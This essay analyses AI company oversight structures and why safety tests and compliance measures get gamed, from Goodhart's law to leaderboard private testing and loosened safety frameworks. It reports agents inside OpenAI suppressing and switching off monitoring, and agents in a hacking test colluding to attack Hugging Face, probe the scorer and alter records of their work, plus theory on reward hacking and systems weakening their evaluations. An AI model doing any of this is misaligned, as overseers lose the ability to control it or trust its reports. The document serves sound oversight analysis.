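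Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. But if a state with subpoena powers struggles to get details, a part-time committee may struggle too, although it has the advantage of being part of the company.

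OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI company has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other companies have the same problem, that is a reason to examine their internal oversight too, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's was adequate.

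Boone reports that Bonta also drew some of his evidence from OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A board that relies on those alerts could receive a reassuring report because the monitoring had failed.

Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total would be far higher if the court counted each misled user as a violation. The court orders could matter more for internal oversight than the penalties, because a judge could require changes that the foundation had the power to demand but had not secured.

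### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust has places for five outside trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic introduced it in 2023 and phased in its powers. The arrangement remained in place after the company's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, but the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

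The trustees can appoint a majority of the board without the founders' votes, but they do not run the company. To stop a release, they would have to learn about the danger and persuade or replace the directors they had appointed. Those directors would then have to instruct the chief executive, who is one of the founders. This could work in a dispute that lasts months, but it would probably be too slow to stop a model due out within days.

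Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's prospectus for investors doesn't make clear who makes the final decision about releasing a dangerous model. He had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Directors can normally instruct a chief executive, but a rule that referred decisions about certain models to them would at least ensure that they heard in time to intervene.

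Frazier also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped choose the first trustees, and may have picked people who would defend the company's mission against investors, or people likely to see that mission as the founders do. In the second case, a trustee could have no financial stake in the company and still be open to cultural capture.

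Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it described a failsafe that let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large the supermajority had to be. If the listed company used such a rule with a two-thirds threshold, founders who voted together would need about a third of the remaining votes to override the trustees. Other shareholders could not override the trustees without the support of at least some founders. The founders' votes would therefore protect the trust from impatient investors, but much less from the founders themselves.

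A failsafe of this kind may be reasonable, since trustees can also be foolish or captured, and without an override there may be no way to remove them. But a supermajority is easiest to assemble when founders and investors both want to release something the trustees think is unsafe, which is when the trust matters most.

The trust would also face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. Trustees could lawfully replace four directors over a safety dispute, only for the staff to leave with the founders. Anthropic's structure may reduce that risk if employees joined because they believe in the mission and see the trustees as its guardians. Nobody has tested this, and since the listing, employees and investors can see daily how a dispute affects the share price.

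Like OpenAI's commercial arm, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as those of shareholders. It is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty. Someone harmed by a released model therefore can't sue the directors for weighing the public's interests badly.

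### Who has the last word on paper

Many AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. A framework could specify in advance who may stop a release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

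The companies scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes decision-making, board oversight, audit and transparency, was 20%. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or had a veto.

| What the study measured | Result |
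|---|---|
| Risk governance, median company | 20% |
| Risk governance, combining the best score on each criterion | 75% |
| A dedicated executive in charge of risk, median company | 0% |
| The same criterion, Anthropic | 75% |
| The same criterion, G42, Cohere and Microsoft | 25% each |
| Involvement of internal auditors | 7 of 12 companies scored 0% |

The 75% in the second row is the score a hypothetical company would get by copying the best existing practice on every governance criterion. No company has done this, but each practice is already in use somewhere in the industry, so it is hard to argue that they are all impossible. Among the four areas in the study, governance had the largest gap between the median and the best practice. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is partly because companies can borrow governance arrangements from older industries, while some methods for analysing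 AI risk do not exist yet.

The study measured what companies had written down, but a company can have a powerful safety committee that its framework barely mentions, or describe an excellent one and then ignore it. The criteria build on an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, and a different team might have weighted them differently. They also set a demanding standard, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their rules. These limitations don't explain why a company would leave unclear who can say no, since writing that down takes little effort.

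One possible reason is that clear commitments create legal risk. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains uncertain. A company that says it "may consider" a pause, instead of promising to pause at a specific point, has made almost no commitment it could break. Companies can also withdraw clear promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause.

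### Boards that only advise

Some companies have asked outsiders for advice without giving them any power over the business. Google announced an eight-member council on the ethics of AI and other new technologies on 26 March 2019. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

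The employees may have been right about James, and Google may have chosen the members carelessly, but either way nothing protected the council from the company that created it. Staff pressure reversed a decision within days, as it did at OpenAI, where employees wanted their chief executive reinstated. Google's employees wanted to change who gave advice on ethics. Employees can be a check on managers or on a company's overseers, depending on what they care about.

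Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, took its ethics board more seriously for several years. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced a plan to develop such drones to stop school shootings, although board members had urged the company to hold back.

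Nine members, a majority of the board, resigned in June 2022, and Axon paused the project. The resignations drew far more attention to the board's objection than its vote had, but the members could resign only once. Smith had also announced the pause before the resignations became public, so public criticism of the plan may also have influenced him. The earlier advice on facial recognition shows that an advisory board can influence a company when the company gives up little by following its advice. In the drone case, Smith believed he had an urgent answer to a massacre and went ahead without the board's support.

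Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, so the company can't simply cut off salaries after a ruling it dislikes. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts and accounts unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also respond publicly to the board's wider recommendations, but it can reject them.

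In May 2021 the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected to leaving it open-ended, and the company then set a term of two years. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April the board criticised the company for making the changes hastily and without publishing an assessment of their effect on human rights. The board had authority over individual posts, so it could not block the policy changes, which affected millions of posts.

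A safety committee at an AI company could end up in the same position if it could block individual models while managers remained free to rewrite the tests and thresholds for all of them. OpenAI's committee formally has broader powers than that, but to use them well, it would have to notice when a threshold had changed and understand why.

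## Why a measure stops working once companies must pass it

A safety committee that can halt a release usually relies on test scores to decide when to do so. A score that is a good guide to danger when nothing depends on it can become unreliable once a company needs a certain score to launch.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed this problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and high inflation explained part of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart reviewed Britain's troubled experience in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

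At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He recalled in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that he had meant this as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited evidence. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audits of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*. Her wording is stronger than Goodhart's, and too strong if taken literally, because a measure can lose some of its value and still be worth having.

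The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law in the 1970s. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught them the answers to specific questions. Pressure on some American police forces to solve a larger share of crimes damaged justice as well as the statistics, because burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to extra burglaries, including some they probably hadn't committed.

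Goodhart added that authorities who set a target may overlook manipulation because they want to claim success. A regulator that has promised safer AI, for example, looks better when scores rise, even if the rise comes from manipulation.

A safety test is informative because a bad answer from an unprepared model is often a sign of a wider fault. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three things that weaken this connection: training a model on the test's questions, reporting results selectively, and tuning the model to please the people who grade it.

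*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law, one of which requires no dishonesty. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model, all with a true score of 71, and chance moves each result up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest result will be about 80 on average. A company that submits the top scorer may believe it has found a better model.

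### Five kinds of conduct

People use the word "gaming" for at least five kinds of conduct, most of them usually legal.

| What the company does | Example | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts effort to what the test measures | It fixes faults the test covers and neglects the rest | Legal |
| Chooses which results to report | It runs five tests and publishes the best two | Legal, unless it had a duty to report everything or the selection is misleading enough to break the law |
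| Places a product just outside a threshold | It trains a model with slightly less computing power than a law covers | Legal, unless the law forbids avoidance |
| Changes the measure itself | It lowers its own pass mark or lobbies for an easier test | Legal if it uses no bribery or deception and breaks no binding commitment |
| Commits fraud | It reports tests it never ran | Illegal |

Shifting effort towards what a test measures is the hardest response to criticise, because targets exist to make people do it. If a test covers the worst dangers, a company that concentrates on them may make its model much safer, in which case the shift isn't gaming.

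Companies can also avoid a rule that applies above a threshold by staying just below it. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company that stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ avoids the presumption, though its model is probably about as dangerous as one just over the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which makes this tactic less reliable.

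A company can pass a test by changing the measure instead of the model. If it lowers the pass mark from 80 to 70, a model that scored 75 now passes. The change may be justified, since the old mark may have been arbitrary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and explain material changes to their safety frameworks, so outsiders can at least see those changes and argue about them.

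Selective reporting can turn into fraud. A company that publishes two results and says it ran five tests leaves readers less informed but doesn't lie to them. It would be lying if it said it had run only those two tests.

### Rewarding part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why honest people also neglect what nobody measures. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

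In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. The worker gets a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured output. People enjoy some work, so without a bonus the worker will still do a certain amount and is willing to divide it as the employer asks. With a bonus, each hour on the unmeasured task costs the worker money. If the two tasks are equally tiring per hour, the worker spends every hour on the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best bonus in this model is zero.

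The best bonus is different if the tasks affect each other less strongly. When the employer can measure the first task precisely and the worker does some of both, it is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on one task rises as the worker puts more effort into the other. C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker puts more effort into that same task.

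Suppose both tasks are worth 10. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus for the measured task is 5. If work on one task makes the other easier and C₁₂/C₂₂ is −0.5, the best bonus is 15. Strong rewards for a measured task can therefore help the unmeasured one, but only when the tasks complement each other.

An oversight board's permission to launch a model may be worth far more to a company than any bonus. Approving every model whatever its score would be the nearest equivalent to a fixed wage, but it would defeat the purpose of having a board. A board could instead base approval partly on how the company raised the score.

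Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could have one team prepare for required tests and another look for dangers that no test covers, with a budget that doesn't depend on scores. This would work only if managers had a reason besides approval to care about the second team's findings.

### Four weeks to launch

Suppose the board requires a score of 80 and a company's new model scores 50. The company can patch the model's answers to known test questions, which adds 8 points a week and removes 1 unit of real risk. Or it can repair the causes of the bad answers, which adds 3 points a week but removes 6 units.

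The company needs 30 more points. Patching takes 3.75 weeks and removes 3.75 units of risk, while repair takes 10 weeks and removes 60. Both models score 80, so a board that sees only the score can't tell which one was repaired.

If the launch is four weeks away, the company can pass in time only by patching. Four weeks of repair would remove 24 units of risk but leave the score at 62. The board would reject the repaired model and approve a patched one that was much more dangerous.

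The company could also combine the two methods. To reach 80 in four weeks, it would need to spend at least 3.6 weeks on patching, leaving at most 0.4 weeks for repair. This split would remove 6 units of risk. With each additional week before launch, it could remove another 9 units and still pass, up to a total of 60 at ten weeks. In this example, a later deadline makes the model safer even though the test and the pass mark stay the same.

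The numbers are invented, and the problem disappears if repair raises the score as quickly as patching. If repair added 8 points a week, a company that chose it would also pass in 3.75 weeks and would remove 22.5 units.

Patching at least does some good here. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) warn of a "strong" form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure higher eventually makes the real outcome worse. This could happen if patching taught a model to recognise tests and behave well only during them. They argue that nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins. They write about how hard developers train AI systems, but their argument also gives a board reason to doubt that a model scoring 95 is safer than one scoring 80.

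### Gaming a test and weakening it

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI training, with the AI system as the worker and its developer as the employer. Reward hacking means getting high scores without doing what the developer wanted.

They assume that good work has N aspects and that the evaluation covers only K of them. The system has limited effort to divide among them. Let w be an aspect's real value to the developer, r the reward the evaluation gives for it, and λ the degree to which the system follows the evaluation instead of the developer's real aims. The system then behaves as if a measured aspect were worth

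λr + (1 − λ)w,

and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. If λ is 0.6 and both w and r are 10, the system treats the aspect as worth 10 when the evaluation covers it and 4 when it doesn't.

Wang and Huang's first result is that the system puts too little effort into unmeasured aspects, so the overall outcome is worse than it could have been. The loss is certain if every aspect deserves some effort. The result does not apply if the evaluation covers everything, as a formal mathematical check of a small program might, but AI safety evaluations are a long way from that. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only known risks that their designers had defined in advance.

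The second result concerns AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. An evaluator has to check each tool and how the tools work together. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools need at least 55 checks and 100 tools need at least 5,050. An evaluator with the budget for five checks per tool can cover at most 91% of the required checks for 10 tools and about 10% for 100. As the number of tools grows, coverage falls towards zero unless the evaluation budget grows roughly with the square of that number.

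Wang and Huang conclude that gaming therefore keeps getting worse, but their proof wrongly treats the first result as showing that lower coverage means greater distortion. In their own model, lower coverage can mean less distortion. Suppose λ is 0.5, all values and rewards are 1, and quality rises with the square root of effort. The loss is about 5% when the evaluation covers one aspect out of two, but only 0.05% when it covers one out of 1,000, because extra attention to one aspect takes little from each of the other 999. The conclusion is more plausible for a system that optimizes almost entirely for its score, since it would neglect all 999.

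So far the evaluation itself has stayed fixed, which Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime. A better test helps in this regime. In what they call the Campbell regime, the system also makes the evaluation less effective, for example by producing work too complicated for evaluators to judge properly, and it may weaken the test faster than they can improve it.

They conjecture that a system starts to do this once it is capable enough. As it improves, it gains less from additional effort on real work, until it gains more from making the evaluation less effective. They suggest that near that point, a more capable system could leave its developer worse off. Their argument assumes that more capable systems are harder to evaluate, and one step of the proof remains unverified.

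| Claim by Wang and Huang | Status |
|---|---|
| Systems put too little effort into unmeasured aspects | Proved, if every aspect deserves some effort |
| Coverage falls towards zero as tools multiply and evaluation budgets lag | Proved |
| Gaming therefore grows without limit | Presented as proved, but the proof has a gap |
| Broader evaluation and better-instilled aims make each other more useful | Supported only by an intuitive argument |
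| Beyond some level of capability, systems weaken their own evaluation | Conjecture |
| Greater capability can then make the outcome worse | Conjecture |

The theory describes AI systems, so applying it to the companies that build them is an analogy. A company can do both kinds of gaming, by training a model on a board's questions or by sending the board more material than reviewers have time to check. But a company also has a reputation to protect and employees who may object, which the theory leaves out.

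### When targets improve what they measure

Some targets do work. In the early 2000s, the English health service gave hospitals star ratings, and managers who missed important targets could lose their jobs. Long waits for treatment fell more in England than in Scotland and Wales, which did not attach such direct penalties to their targets. Some English managers manipulated their figures, but many patients got treatment sooner.

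Waiting times made a good target because patients want shorter waits for their own sake. Most safety tests measure danger less directly, so a board needs to know whether raising the score also reduces the danger.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) precisely distinguishes gaming from improvement. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to free public software projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the policy encourages improvement. If good programmers merely happen to contribute more, an applicant can add contributions without becoming more skilled. The paper proves that designing rewards for improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what.

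A target is safer when it measures something that directly reduces harm. If a board checks that a company has secured its model against theft, a company that passes has made theft harder. By contrast, a model's refusal to answer 500 known questions about weapons is mostly a sign of safety, and a company can get its model to refuse those questions without making it safer.

Even a sign can be a useful target if the easiest way to produce it is to improve the real thing. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* when an evaluation rule can achieve this. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that improvement must be easier than every available form of gaming. In the four-week example, patching was the easier way to gain points.

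Hidden questions can make patching less effective. Suppose the board's test has 100 questions, the company has seen 50 of them, and the model fails half of each group. Patching the 25 known failures raises the score only to 75, so the company has to make repairs that also help with the hidden questions. Those repairs alone still take ten weeks, so if the board keeps the four-week deadline, the company will miss it and may press for an easier test.

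Keeping the questions secret also has drawbacks. A company can't challenge a badly written question it never sees, and hidden questions may leak after repeated use. The board can replace the questions, but that makes this year's scores harder to compare with last year's.

Repeated testing gives companies another reason to make repairs. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model in which real improvements carry over from one round to the next but the benefits of gaming do not, so an evaluator can encourage a wider range of good behaviour. Suppose the board tests the same AI model three times, each time with new questions that old patches don't help with. Patching then takes 3.75 weeks per test, or 11.25 weeks in total, compared with 10 weeks for a repair that lasts. A company that expects all three tests would save time by repairing the model,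 provided it can wait longer for the first approval. Someone independent also has to run the tests, as in Gujarat, where repeat measurements helped to keep pollution auditors honest.

A board might instead raise its pass mark to allow for gaming. If it knows that every company can add 10 points by gaming the test, it can require 90 instead of 80. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows that a similar correction can restore accurate predictions when the scorer knows what manipulation costs. But companies still waste effort on manipulation, and a company that refuses to game the test must reach 90 without the extra points.

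## Evidence that AI tests and compliance measures are gamed

To show that someone gamed an AI test, an investigator has to prove more than motive, since almost every test gives someone a reason to game it. The investigator has to show that the score improved while what it is meant to measure did not, or that someone interfered with the measurement.

Many studies show only an incentive to game the measure. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, which ignore how serious a failure is. In one of their examples, a model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, but requests for sexual content were more than 100 times as common in real conversations. If a test weights both categories equally, a one-point improvement in either raises the score by the same amount, so a company might work on whichever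 is easier. The review does not show that any company has done this.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena (since renamed Arena), turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. The ranking measures users' preferences rather than safety, but a high place brings publicity and customers, so the ranking shows what developers do when a score is worth money.

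Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million contests among 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models developers were testing in secret, they also collected 5,800 contests in early 2025 and used the models' answers about who had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it launched Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from university laboratories. A developer could see how each private version scored and publish only the best result.

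The best of several scores is usually partly luck, but how much is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent figures for its own simulation: a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and elsewhere a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said even that would disappear as new users voted. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of contests, and an 11-point lead fewer than 52%.

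Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live site. Several of them work for Cohere, which has models in the ranking. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other developers' entries between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. That is true and means the scoring worked as intended, but a developer who publishes only the higher of two scores benefits from such chance differences. Two pairs of models are too few to show how large this advantage usually is.

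Choosing the best of several versions isn't always gaming. LMArena argues that private tests help developers find their best model, and users benefit if the company then releases that model. With Llama 4, Meta instead entered an experimental version, tuned for chat, that differed substantially from the one it released, as a researcher interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) recalled. Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had little to do with Meta's language models by then and was leaving after disagreements, so he is not an ideal witness. But the evidence for the switch doesn't depend on his word, because it came to light almost as soon as Llama 4 was released.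 This is demonstrated gaming, since the score belonged to a model the public could not get.

The evidence that developers train their models for the ranking is weaker. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI system, not by voters. The experiment shows that a developer could train for this style of question, but not that the largest developers did. They have the most data for doing so, since Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

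The rules have since changed, but developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw the weaker ones. In May 2025 LMArena (2025) began to mark scores as provisional when more than ten models had been in private testing at once. The label stayed until a model had collected 2,000 new votes after its release. The rules that Arena (2026) published in April apply the label to any released model that its developer first tested anonymously, but they require only "enough" new votes and give no number. New votes will correct a lucky score, but not one that is high because the developer tuned the model to please voters. The April rules also require a developer that offers the public an early preview to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publication of every private score and a limit of perhaps three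 private versions at a time.

On some rankings, the differences between models are too small to mean much even if nobody cheats. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to count as statistical evidence that it was better. Private testing could matter for the other three. One of these leads stops being convincing if the developer secretly tried as few as three versions. Testing related versions inflates the best score less than testing the same number of unrelated ones. In Yang and Chen's illustrations, 27 related versions inflate it about as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would. An oversight board that sees only the winning score doesn't know how many versions the developer tried or how similar they were.

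### Bias audits in New York

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the software every year for racial and sex bias. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares the rates at which the software selects people from different groups. If it passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

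*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in the first months of the law, 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. These figures can't establish that almost all the employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it.

The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. Suppose an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, the interview 30% and experience 30% has to get an audit. If it raised the interview to 45% and cut experience to 15%, it would no longer need one, as long as the score couldn't overrule the interviewers. The employer could make this change on paper and go on hiring as before, and applicants would have no way to tell.

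*Null Compliance* takes its name from this problem. An employer that has published nothing may have no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding an embarrassing audit. Only the last is clearly an attempt to evade the law. The 18 published audits would mean that 90% complied if 20 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, but only about 9% if half of the 391 did.

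Employers have a strong incentive to hide a bad result. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a published audit showing discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit under other laws. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but they would look much the same whether hiring software is that fair or employers with worse results withheld them.

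In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law up to June 2025. The auditors had access to the department, though not to every employer. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same set.

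Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the 17 possible violations concerned such things as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence and where companies had posted the results. One company could account for several of them, and some may be honest mistakes, so they don't prove that 17 companies cheated. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so neither check provides evidence about the hundreds of employers in the students' sample that had published none.

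Learning more about those employers would require inspecting how they use their software. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to start such investigations without a complaint. The state auditors concluded that the department can investigate on its own initiative but rarely does. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including one to use interviews and demonstrations of the software, but refused to look for violations nobody had complained about or to study why it received so few complaints. If applicants can't tell whether the law covers them, few will complain, so the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

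WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's enforcement as more aggressive overall since then, under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and with more money and staff. That could help, but it isn't yet evidence about enforcement of the hiring law.

### When companies rewrite their own rules

Comparing successive versions of an AI company's safety rules can show whether the company has loosened them. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and a third major version in February 2026.

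| Subject | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AI that manipulates people's beliefs | One of four tracked categories of severe risk | Outside the framework, under other company rules | Loosened |
| OpenAI: evidence that safeguards work | A scorecard of risk before and after safeguards | A separate report on the safeguards | Tightened |
| OpenAI: behaviour of rivals | No such clause | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Conditional on rivals |
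| Anthropic: pausing | Pause training if safety measures fall behind the model's capabilities | Delay development in narrower circumstances, which depend partly on whether Anthropic is ahead | Loosened and conditional on rivals |
| Anthropic: reporting | No fixed schedule for reports on overall risk | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | Tightened |

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. That is a reasonable way to handle propaganda, but a high score for persuasion no longer triggers safeguards under the framework. OpenAI also said it would use the clause about rivals only after confirming that the risks had really changed, and that it would announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every company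 kept to such a clause, none could let its safeguards fall below the others', but a single careless company could still lead the others to weaken theirs towards its level.

Anthropic said it dropped its original promise because, if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that the science of testing was less clear-cut than it had hoped and that governments had been slow to act. The argument about rivals is serious, since a pause may not make anyone safer if Anthropic loses its lead. But it could justify almost any loosening as long as some competitor is worse, and Anthropic profits from continuing.

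A smaller revision by Anthropic is harder to interpret. In May 2025 it narrowed what its security rules required against theft by its own employees. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under those rules. Anthropic may have found that a requirement was impractical as it prepared to apply the rules for the first time, or it may have weakened a requirement it was about to fail. The public documents are consistent with both explanations.

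A company that revises its rules is more likely to be learning if it can point to new evidence that would have persuaded it even with no launch near. A company that learns should also sometimes find that its old rules were too weak. The signs that a company is instead loosening its rules to fit a model are that it changes a rule shortly before the model would have broken it, explains the change vaguely, and puts nothing in place of the protection it removed. An oversight body could make this easier to judge by requiring the company to test the new model against the old rules as well and publish both results.

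Stelling and colleagues found that some of the twelve frameworks they assessed had become weaker without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them. They also found that several companies measure the risk of a release against what competitors already offer. Suppose each company is willing to release a model that raises the existing risk by up to 10%. After ten such releases in a row, the risk could reach about 2.6 times its original level, so the rules could stop protecting the public even though every company followed them.

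### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

AI systems can game tests without instruction from their developers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability. The first reports, including Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), said the aim was to steal the answers. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring program worked.

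The difference matters because the agents could already produce answers that would have passed. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. Many had tasks that faults in the test had made impossible to solve that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some also tried to alter the records of their own work, and METR found minor but successful attempts at disguise in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

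So the agents did try to corrupt the measurement, and this goes beyond concentrating on what a test rewards. Wang and Huang had conjectured that sufficiently capable systems would start to weaken their own evaluations. The incident shows that a group of agents can attempt it, but one incident can't show that the behaviour begins at a particular level of capability. The faulty tasks may have mattered at least as much. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, according to Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*

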